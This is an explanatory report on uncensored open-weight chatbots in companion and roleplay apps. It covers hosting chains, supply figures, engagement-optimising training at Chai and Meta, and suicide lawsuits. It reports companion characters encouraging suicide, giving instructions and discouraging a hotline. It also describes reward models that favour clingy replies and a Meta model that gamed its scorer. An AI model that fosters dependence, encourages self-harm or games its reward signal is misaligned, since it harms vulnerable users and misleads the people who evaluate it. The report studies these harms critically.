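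A developer who picks an open model for its price may get fewer refusals only as a side effect. Customisation also has uses unrelated to refusals, such as keeping a character's voice consistent.

Privacy is a stronger reason to choose a model that runs on the user's own machine. A writer may not want a company to keep explicit drafts or a record of conversations with an artificial partner. People who use a hosted service may have to weigh privacy against price. OpenRouter, for example, offers a discount to users who share their data. Running the model at home avoids that choice, but it requires suitable hardware and often means using a smaller model.

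Privacy depends on where a model runs, not on whether it is uncensored. A company that hosts an uncensored model can still store the conversations, and an ordinary model is private on a laptop that never sends the text anywhere.

### AI Dungeon and the fear of losing a model

AI Dungeon was an early example of how much a fiction product can depend on the company that supplies its model. The start-up Latitude launched the text adventure in 2019. Players could type any action, and a language model would continue the story. By 2021 the game's best version used OpenAI's GPT-3. That April, OpenAI told Latitude to act after finding that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and Latitude introduced a filter.

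The filter made crude mistakes. *Wired* reported in May 2021 that players complained of getting warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also planned to have staff review flagged stories, which alarmed players who had written sexual fiction about adults and considered it private. Many cancelled their subscriptions. Some moved to NovelAI, a rival that members of the AI Dungeon community launched in June 2021 using open-weight models.

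GPT-3 at that time had little of the refusal training that later became standard, so players were already using a minimally aligned model. The new limits came from OpenAI's rules and Latitude's software. The model's permissiveness did not protect players from these limits, because they reached it through a company. Open weights let NovelAI keep running its model whatever the original maker later decided.

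OpenAI had good reason to demand action against sexual stories about children. Players complained most strongly about false alarms and about having their private text read, and a more accurate filter would have addressed the false alarms. Replika users were similarly shocked in 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay from their companions.

Companies still withdraw AI products at short notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the end of its video app Sora in March 2026, and that a three-year licensing deal with Disney collapsed as a result. If Disney can lose a supplier this way, a small roleplay service has reason to want its own copy of the model it uses. A downloaded model changes only if its owner changes it, but the owner has to pay for servers and fix any faults.

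### What the large companies allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, leaves more room for fiction than many users assume. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces the Model Spec's rule on erotica and extreme gore, which tells the model to avoid both except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. In one example, a user requests a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. An explicit continuation counts as bad, while a refusal and a non-explicit continuation both count as good.

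A writer can therefore get a love scene in one reply and a refusal in another, with both replies following the rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, adds that the model may edit, translate or otherwise transform erotic or gory text that the user supplies. The Model Spec bans sexual content involving minors in every context, even when the user supplies the text. OpenAI has continued to revise the Model Spec, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a version dated 18 August 2026.

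Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, according to its own usage study. Google's December 2024 policy forbids content made for sexual gratification but allows exceptions on artistic grounds. xAI was more permissive, and in July 2025 it added a flirtatious animated companion with a sexual mode to its Grok app.

OpenAI also planned to allow erotica in ChatGPT. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would get access once the company could check their ages. The company scheduled the launch for December, postponed it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. In the meantime, a user on its community forum complained that ChatGPT's replies contradicted OpenAI's policy by stating that explicit content would never return.

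According to The Next Web, engineers found it hard to get explicit writing reliably from models trained to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Investors also saw too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan and that the age check mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them through.

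The feature had still not launched by September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. OpenAI has tightened the rules for younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version, introduced in August for every user the company identifies as under 18, that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

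## How do developers turn these models into products?

To turn a language model into a companion or a game, a developer adds software that describes the character, supplies relevant parts of earlier conversations and selects which reply the user sees. Several companies may share this work, and each can limit harm in different ways. The developer also chooses what to optimise the product for, and many companion services optimise for how long people stay.

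### One message, step by step

Suppose someone is chatting with Rowan, a lighthouse keeper character on a roleplay app, and types that it is past midnight and she should go to bed.

The service can check a user's message before the model processes it. Meta's service for creating and chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger uses software to reject unsafe messages (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Chai, a companion app, told eSafety that it sends flagged messages to a different model, which it has trained to reply that the text is inappropriate.

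If the message passes, the software assembles the text that the model will continue. Nie and colleagues write this input as

x = [system prompt, character instructions, conversation history].

The parts usually have different authors. The service writes the system prompt, another user may have written Rowan's character card, and the user and the model write the chat history together. Any of them can steer the conversation towards harm or away from it. Nomi, another companion service, told eSafety that it had added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject sexual material involving children and encouragement of self-harm. Venice's 2025 developer documentation, by contrast, describes default instructions meant to keep replies uncensored and natural. A developer can add to these defaults or switch them off.

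The software also supplies Rowan's memory, and may add stored notes, such as the name of the user's sister, to the recent messages. Space is limited, and the hundred-exchange roleplay described earlier, at 30,000 tokens, would almost fill the 32,000 or so that one hosting company allows on its chat plan. Once the space is full, the software has to drop or summarise something, and the developer decides what. If it keeps the sister's name but loses the user's remark that she is fifteen, later safeguards cannot take her age into account.

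The model then writes a reply. Trained refusals take effect at this step, so the model's maker, or whoever modified the model, has the most influence here. Some services generate several candidate replies and use a second model to pick one, so the reply a user sees depends heavily on what the second model scores highly. Chai told eSafety that it uses such a model to screen out sexual and self-harm material on the models it hosts.

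A final filter may check the chosen reply before the user sees it, as on Character.AI. The user can then answer, ask for a different reply, report it or close the app. The service may record these actions and use them in training. Of the four companies that eSafety questioned, only Chub AI said it did not train models on users' conversations.

An uncensored model therefore lacks one of several safeguards. A careful developer could keep the others, but a careless one may have few safeguards beyond those built into the model. Chub AI did not check its models' replies and relied on picking models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

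### Who controls the conversation

Developers can get a model in four main ways, which give different people control over the conversation.

| Route | Who can see the chat | Who can change the model | Who can stop the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, reached through its maker's interface | The app and the maker | The maker | The app or the maker |
| Hosted open-weight model | The app and the host | The app or the host, by switching versions | The app or the host |
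| Company's own tuned model | The company and any contractors | The company | The company |
| Model on the user's machine | The user | The user | The user |

A developer who uses a closed model sends every conversation to the model's maker. dphn, the group behind the Dolphin family of uncensored models, lists the drawbacks on the page for its roleplay model, *Venice Role Play Uncensored*. It says the maker can change a version without notice, applies the same limits to every kind of product, and can see all the queries. dphn has a reason to stress these problems because it offers an alternative, but AI Dungeon's experience with OpenAI supports some of its claims. The maker's access and control also let it step in when a product is causing harm.

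A hosted open-weight model can involve a longer chain of companies. Venice lists Janitor AI among the apps its users have connected to its service, and OpenRouter's *Venice* page lists a single host for the Venice edition of Dolphin. A roleplayer's message might pass through Janitor AI, OpenRouter and Venice to reach a model that Mistral built and dphn modified. Any of the three services could block the message, but Mistral never receives it and cannot recall the model.

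Some hosts promise not to keep records of conversations. Featherless (2026), which lists 781 uncensored models and charges $25 a month for unlimited chat, states that it does not log prompts or replies. Venice makes a similar promise. These promises cover only what the host stores afterwards, because it still has to process the text to produce a reply. Storing nothing reduces what can leak, but it also means that nobody can review a conversation that went badly unless the app or the user kept a copy.

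A company that tunes and runs its own model has the most control, but many people may also read its users' conversations. At Meta, for example, annotators judge replies in real users' conversations after software has filtered the data for privacy and safety.

Companion companies often combine several ways of obtaining and tuning models. When eSafety asked companies what types of model they used, Character.AI classed 33 percent of its models as its own, 52 percent as commercial models that someone had already tuned and 15 percent as models tuned by the online community. Two thirds of Nomi's were commercial models as first released. Chub AI used only community-tuned models and had tuned 56 percent of them further. These figures are shares of each company's models, including some that only convert text to speech or check content, so they don't show which model answers most messages. Companies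 also don't always run the models they own. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's own models, and it checked users' messages but not the replies.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else can read or stop the conversation. Many uncensored models are small enough to run this way. In the collection that 10a Labs studied, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that many laptops can run. Nobody can remotely fix a model on the user's machine, so a user who wants a safer version has to find and install it.

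### Where uncensored models come from

Developers who want an uncensored model can usually use an existing one. 10a Labs surveyed these models by searching Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific makers. It then sorted the 17,727 results with OpenAI's GPT-5, which rejected 30.3 percent as irrelevant.

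That left 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, along with 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Most of the copies are compressed, which means they store each parameter less precisely. A model with 24 billion parameters takes up about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 12 at 4 bits. Compression reduces quality somewhat, but it may let a model that needed a specialised server fit on a good home computer.

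There were about 2.4 copies for each original. One maker's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other makers' originals averaged just under two. Three accounts produced 52 percent of all copies. The largest takes public requests for models to convert, and the owner of one of the other two says they belong to the same team. If so, a single team made about 40 percent of the copies.

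These copies make takedowns much less effective. Hugging Face can delete an original model's page, but that does not delete the compressed versions on other accounts, on the separate download service Ollama or on people's own disks. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account with the second-largest number of copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackaged models. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist, but does not say how many of the 936 are still available elsewhere.

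The supply is also vulnerable because it relies on a few large redistributors. Without them, new uncensored models would probably be harder to install, because most makers don't produce the compressed versions themselves. Ease of installation seems to matter more to developers than how many models are available. New applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. This rise began before automated tools pushed production of original models from about 89 a month to 338. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43 percent of applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 percent. The Dolphin family, which Ollama offers ready to install, powered 30 percent of applications.

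### What the applications do

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, while cybersecurity tools and document processing each made up 16 percent. Only 92 applications, or 5.6 percent, were for sexual roleplay (76) or sexual storytelling (16). A classifier labelled 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious.

The malicious label covered tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails. A sexual story generator could fit that last description without being intended to hurt anyone. The other 75 percent were all labelled ambiguous, so the published split has no category for harmless applications, such as one that summarises invoices.

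A single AI classifier assigned the labels, and nobody checked a sample by hand to see how often it was wrong. Even a modest error rate could change the result considerably. Suppose the classifier caught every malicious application but also mislabelled 10 percent of the others. If M is the true number of malicious applications, then

M + 0.1 × (1,643 − M) = 411, so M ≈ 274.

The true share would be about 17 percent instead of 25. If the classifier missed malicious applications, the share could instead be higher. The counts of models also depend on the same kind of unchecked sorting, and they count pages rather than distinct models.

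The figure of 92 probably understates roleplay. Featherless, a vendor, has the impression that fiction and roleplay is the category that "sends most people looking for uncensored models in the first place". This could be true despite the GitHub count, because a roleplayer can connect an existing program such as SillyTavern to an uncensored model without writing an application, whereas someone automating office work may have to write one. Many of the general chatbots could also play a character. The sexual roleplay and storytelling projects averaged only 3.7 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that most were small personal projects.

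Some people use uncensored models without installing anything. In 10a Labs' collection, 110 applications mentioned connecting to the messaging app Telegram. Someone chatting with a Telegram bot may not know which model is replying or who runs it.

### Venice and the commercial version

Venice has both drawn on this hobbyist supply and added to it. After the company commissioned its edition of Dolphin, hobbyists published 73 repackaged versions of it. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that used either Venice's service or the commissioned model, including coding assistants, chatbots and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercrime.

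OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) advertised the commissioned model with a refusal rate of 2.2 percent, compared with 71 percent for Claude and 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These are marketing figures for models that are now old. Refusal rates also depend heavily on which questions are asked, so the 2.2 percent is not comparable with the roughly 26 percent implied by Sokhansanj's survey of uncensored models.

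Venice and dphn then built a model for roleplay. According to dphn, they started from the earlier 24-billion-parameter Venice model, gave it two further stages of pre-training, and then trained it briefly on a small number of example answers. They aimed to make the most uncensored version of Mistral's model for Venice's characters while keeping its ability to follow instructions. The developer sets the character, mood and rules through the system prompt.

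modelcompare.dev's *Venice Role Play Uncensored* gives the release date as 20 February 2026 and the price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. OpenRouter lists the general uncensored model at $0.20 and $0.90. If 200 of the 300 tokens in each exchange are the model's reply, the hundred-exchange roleplay would cost about 79 cents on the roleplay model and 32 cents on the general one. Venice can evidently charge more for a model suited to fiction, even though both have few refusals.

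dphn also reports that the roleplay model became the default for all Venice users, under the name Venice Uncensored. Someone who opens Venice for help with a spreadsheet may therefore get a model trained for adventure stories. Other parts of the service are more restricted. In the 2025 documentation, Venice's image editor ran on a model that blocked explicit sexual images and real-world violence. By the time of 10a Labs' study, Venice also sold access to closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because those models run only on systems that their makers authorise, a chat with one of them has to leave Venice's own servers.

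A company that charges by the token earns more when people keep talking. With a flat monthly fee, extra messages add costs but no revenue, though the company still needs people to renew. Under either model, the company has a reason to measure whether people come back.

### Training for engagement

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai published an unusually clear account of how a companion company can train for engagement. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2021 with no refusal training. They used a version tuned on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland.

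They then needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they labeled replies by how Chai's users had already responded to them. A reply counted as engaging (y = 1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and unengaging (y = 0) otherwise. With K = 1, any answer from the user was enough. The team later settled on K = 2.

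A second, much smaller model learned to predict this label from the reply and the recent conversation:

R(reply) = P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far).

The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and the software showed the one with the highest R, without any change to the chatbot itself.

In Rowan's case, the four candidates might be a goodnight, a question about tomorrow, the start of a story about a shipwreck and a confession that he gets lonely when the user leaves. If their scores were 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85 (numbers invented for this example), the user would see the confession because it has the highest score. Nobody instructed Rowan to be clingy. The scoring model learns to rank a goodnight low because it tends to end the conversation, even when the user needs sleep. Chai's tests measured how long people stayed, not which kinds of reply kept them there.

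In one live experiment, the team assigned new users to a chatbot with no scoring model or to one of three versions whose scoring models predicted different things, and followed them for 30 days. The gains below are relative to the chatbot with no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
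| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If, without the scoring model, 10 in 100 users had still been active after a month, a 30.3 percent gain would have raised that to 13. Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations was the least successful at bringing people back. Users ask for a different reply when they are dissatisfied, so reducing those requests may have made them happier with the service. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the first version can be distinguished from the other two, but those two can't be ranked confidently.

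Training the scoring model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added 5. This made users' conversations valuable to Chai, which also published an anonymised set of 50 million partial conversations. Deliberately delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 percent. A safety check that slowed replies would therefore do worse in tests of conversation length, even if it prevented harm.

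Parts of the paper are still in rough draft, with "X%" in place of some results, and the absolute retention rates are missing. But the experiments were large and randomised, which makes the main finding credible. Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), again measured chatbot quality by retention and engagement.

### Newer engagement training

The choice of signal can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts users can add to messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, stronger training earned more hearts, but the most heavily trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps the model learned to do this because users often put a heart on a warm goodbye. Chai's signal would have penalised these unnecessary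 endings.

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta. Nie and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary model with its safety training intact, and produced 15 versions, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team trained a scoring model to predict their choices. The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to help select training examples because users' behaviour was a noisy signal. Unlike Chai in 2023, Meta then trained the chatbot itself to write higher-scoring replies.

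Each new version ran for a week against the previous one, usually with 10 percent of traffic going to each. The two main measures were breadth, based on how regularly people used the service during the week, and depth, the total use among those who used it. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth.

Version 12 was the exception, with depth falling by 2.9 percent. The scoring model had rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on real users' prompts, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal testers. The chatbot had learned to score higher without becoming more engaging to people, and it had also started using far more emojis. Meta afterwards treated a rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

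Meta also reduced refusals it considered unnecessary. On real users' prompts, these fell from more than 20 percent of replies to under 5 percent, and preachy replies became less common in internal tests. An AI judge labelled some of the replies, so the figures depend on which refusals it classed as reasonable. Meta kept safety data in the training mix, ran automatic checks on characters and conversations, and had testers try to break each model before release. A company can therefore make a chatbot more permissive and engaging without using an uncensored model.

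The same live tests would have had trouble detecting dependence, because the breadth score would have risen whether someone came back every day for the good stories or because she had stopped seeing her friends.

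## What do the suicide and self-harm cases show?

Families and state officials have linked several deaths to long conversations with chatbots, but no US court has yet found a chatbot maker liable for a death or injury. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal dockets and attorneys general's filings up to 25 October 2026 and found one substantive ruling, several settlements and no judgment on the facts. The review appears on an app maker's website and covers only American cases. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described liability as an open question.

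Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from allegations, companies' statements and chats that journalists have read. But several of the most serious cases clearly involved moderated services, so a lack of refusals can't be the whole cause.

### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* interviewed the widow of a man in his thirties who had died by suicide. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and for about six weeks before his death he had talked intensely with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. In the chats, which the newspaper read, Eliza told him that he loved it more than he loved his wife and spoke of living with him in paradise. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations.

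Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, the open-weight model without refusal training that Chai also used in its engagement experiments. This is the only death discussed here that plainly involved a minimally aligned model. But one of Chai's founders told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame GPT-J's makers, because Chai had tuned the model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. The company had nothing to gain by admitting this, so it is fairly strong evidence that the product mattered too.

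After Chai learned of the death, it added a message directing users to sources of help. When *Vice* then tried the app, it still produced harmful replies about suicide.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest legal record concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023 and died on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her case go ahead. The facts in that order are her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

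According to Garcia, her son talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app, and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with Daenerys before he died.

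Character.AI filtered sexually explicit text at the time, but Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that its pop-up messages about a suicide hotline were not yet active when Setzer died. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. After the ruling, the company said its goal was to provide a space that is "engaging and safe", according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

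In court the companies relied mostly on legal arguments. They said that the free-speech protections of the US First Amendment barred every claim, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the other claims proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The companies had compared their characters to those in video games but had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

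Moen recounts that Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Conway's examples were the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Both are features of the app rather than the model, so a family could make the same claim against a service whose model refuses a great deal. Garcia's case against Google rested partly on the model itself, but she alleged that it was defective because it seemed too human, not because it refused too little.

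*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the judge could not consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems its employees had raised in 2021. A full trial could have addressed both objections.

### The settlements

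Garcia's case ended without a trial. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring it again. Three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month, including one from the parents of a 13-year-old in Colorado and another from two parents in Texas.

Moen found that a plaintiff in New York described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The terms are not on the docket. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a trial and to keep internal documents private, so the settlements are not evidence that the chats caused the deaths. The settlements also ended the best chance so far to examine complete chat logs, medical records and company emails in open court.

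### What journalists saw for themselves

In February 2025, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old who had spent five months talking to Erin, a companion on the app Nomi. Nowatzki was not suicidal; he explored the limits of chatbots for a podcast. He steered the story until Erin had died and was speaking to him from the afterlife. When he talked of joining her, Erin encouraged him to end his life and gave him instructions. A second companion he set up later did the same after far less prompting.

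Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, told Nowatzki that it cared about suicide awareness but did not want to censor its AI's language and thoughts. The company told Guo that blindly rejecting sensitive topics also has severe consequences. This worry is reasonable because someone in despair might take an abrupt refusal as another rejection. But a companion can keep talking about despair without encouraging suicide or explaining how to do it. Nomi's hidden instruction against encouraging self-harm, mentioned earlier, is an attempt at this.

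Character.AI had similar failures. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests that *Futurism* ran shortly after Garcia sued. The reporters found many characters devoted to suicide. Some were advertised as skilled in suicide prevention, yet drew users into roleplay that romanticised suicide. When the reporters told one character that they wanted help from people, it acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

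These tests are better evidence of what the chatbots would write than any complaint, because the journalists chose the prompts and read the replies. Nobody in the tests was at risk, so they don't show how such replies affect a vulnerable person.

### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a US state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that the app encouraged suicide and self-injury and lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate filters. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18 in November 2025, but Kentucky contends that children could get around this by giving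 a false birthdate.

The complaint also relies on a 2023 interview in which cofounder Noam Shazeer said that large companies were wary of launching products that "can say anything", and that he had wanted to launch as fast as possible. His remarks support the claim that the company put speed first, but they don't show that a slower launch would have prevented any particular injury.

Kentucky first filed the complaint with many passages blacked out. On 7 October Coleman filed a full version, which Horwitz (2026) describes for Reuters. The full version cites chats from 2025 in which characters insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance, recommended dangerous behaviour and encouraged another user who was thinking about self-injury. It also cites an email to the company's help centre about a character that became hostile to a user and mocked their mental illness.

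The filing doesn't give every user's age, though it alleges that some were children, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Such transcripts could have come from a distressed teenager, an adult playing a dark scene or an investigator testing the filters, and would be evidence of something different in each case. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which Kentucky did not sue, said it had no role in developing Character.AI's products.

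Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app and could not reproduce the alleged behaviour. One reporter's attempt in October 2026 is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025, especially since the company had added crisis tools in between.

### The ChatGPT cases

The lawsuits against OpenAI are the clearest sign that these problems extend beyond permissive models and companion apps. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with suicide and to direct people to support.

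Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died about seven months later, in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, the safeguards repeatedly directed him to help but did not stop ChatGPT from helping him plan his death.

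Other families have made similar claims. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, believes that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer, according to KQED. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother claims ChatGPT failed to intervene over 18 months before her 24-year-old daughter's death. By December 2026 the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

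States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state suits on 14 October. Those eight share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one set of arguments rather than eight independent investigations.

| Case | User's age | Time with the chatbot | Model's own restrictions | Filters and crisis messages | Basis |
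|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, Belgium | Thirties | About 6 weeks | None trained in | No crisis message until after the death | Widow's account; newspaper read the chats |
| Character.AI, Garcia | 14 | 10½ months | Extent not public | Sexual-content filter; no suicide pop-up | Allegations; settled |
| Nomi, Nowatzki | 46 | 5 months | Extent not public | Company resisted blocking the topic | Journalist's report; user was testing |
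| Character.AI, Kentucky | Some allegedly children | Not known | Extent not public | Filters, which Kentucky calls inadequate | Allegations |
| ChatGPT, Raine | 16 | About 7 months | Trained to refuse and refer to help | Referrals to help | Allegations |
| ChatGPT, Habib | 15 | Not known | Trained to refuse and refer to help | Not known for these chats | Allegations |
| ChatGPT, Canada | 24 | 18 months, as alleged | Trained to refuse and refer to help | Allegedly never intervened | Allegations |

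The Character.AI cases support the point less firmly than they seem to. The company moderated its service but has not published how thoroughly it trained its models to refuse. It may have put a filter on a model with little refusal training, which would explain these cases, but that explanation doesn't work for ChatGPT.

Refusals may still be useful. Raine's case, for example, might have ended differently if ChatGPT had declined consistently. But the cases show that this kind of harm does not come only from uncensored models, and that choosing a model with ordinary safety training does not make a service safe.

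### How a long conversation could go wrong

After months of affectionate roleplay, the text the model continues is mostly a love story between two people who can't bear to be apart. A 200-token safety instruction would make up less than 1 percent of the 30,000 tokens in the hundred-exchange roleplay described earlier. Developers can train a model to give such instructions extra weight, so the instruction may influence the model more than its length suggests. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and the models that Lu and colleagues tested drifted within fifteen turns.

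Models also tend to go along with the user's mood. In one exchange in the *Garcia* order, Setzer called the world cruel and himself meaningless, and promised to keep living so that he could get back to Daenerys. The character promised the same in return, then asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. That reply is plausible in a romance, but a friend would probably have asked why he felt meaningless, and might have told his parents.

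Fiction makes it hard to tell what the user means. Characters in stories die, grieve and meet again in the afterlife, and a model has learned from many such scenes. According to Roose, when Setzer told Daenerys openly that he thought about suicide, the character told him not to talk like that. In their last messages he spoke of coming home to her, which within the story meant a lovers' reunion, and she encouraged him to come. A filter that checked each message for words about suicide would probably not have blocked those messages.

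The same ambiguity can arise outside companion apps. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2025 that ChatGPT had treated some of Raine's questions as research for a story. In Nowatzki's case, the fictional afterlife gave Erin a reason within the plot to want him to die.

This explanation fits the affectionate chats better than the hostile ones in Kentucky's complaint. A model that insults a user who already feels worthless may be agreeing with the user's self-image, but it could just as well be playing a bully character that another user wrote. There is no way to tell which without the character cards and the earlier messages.

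An uncensored model would probably do worse in all these situations, because it would lack even the tendency to stop when a user states the danger outright. How much worse is unknown. Researchers could find out by running the same simulated conversations through a model and its uncensored version, with and without a filter that reads the whole conversation. Some of the conversations would state the danger openly, and others would hide it in a story.

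### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Lawsuits and news reports can't be used to count how many people chatbots have harmed, because they cover only cases where families found the chats and went public. Setzer's therapist did not know about the app, and chatbot use before other deaths may have gone undiscovered. The number of suits also grows when lawyers look for clients or an earlier case settles.

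The number of users matters as well. Kentucky's complaint puts Character.AI's at more than 20 million a month. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year if the app had no effect, a figure chosen for illustration. That would be

20,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 2,000 deaths a year.

Some of those people would have talked to a character shortly before they died, and their families might understandably see a connection. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 200 more deaths, and nobody could distinguish them from the other 2,000 by reading transcripts. If it instead lowered the risk by a tenth, it would prevent 200 deaths, but court records would not show this.

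Causation is hard to establish even in a single case. A teenager may become depressed because he spends his evenings with a chatbot, or he may turn to the chatbot because he is already depressed, and each can make the other worse. In Garcia's account, the app came first and the decline followed within months. That order is consistent with her claim, but many mental illnesses also begin in adolescence.

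A randomised trial that counted deaths would be unethical, and it would also have to be enormous. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 deaths per 100,000, a study would need about 4.3 million people in each group for a year.

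A more practical method would be to compare the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar people who did not, using their phone and account records and adjusting for earlier mental illness. Coroners would need to look for these records routinely, even when nobody suspects a chatbot was involved. For more common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts or contacting a helpline, companies could safely run randomised tests of protective features.

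AI companies already have some data on how often users bring up suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. To learn whether the replies helped, researchers would need to know what happened to those people afterwards.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

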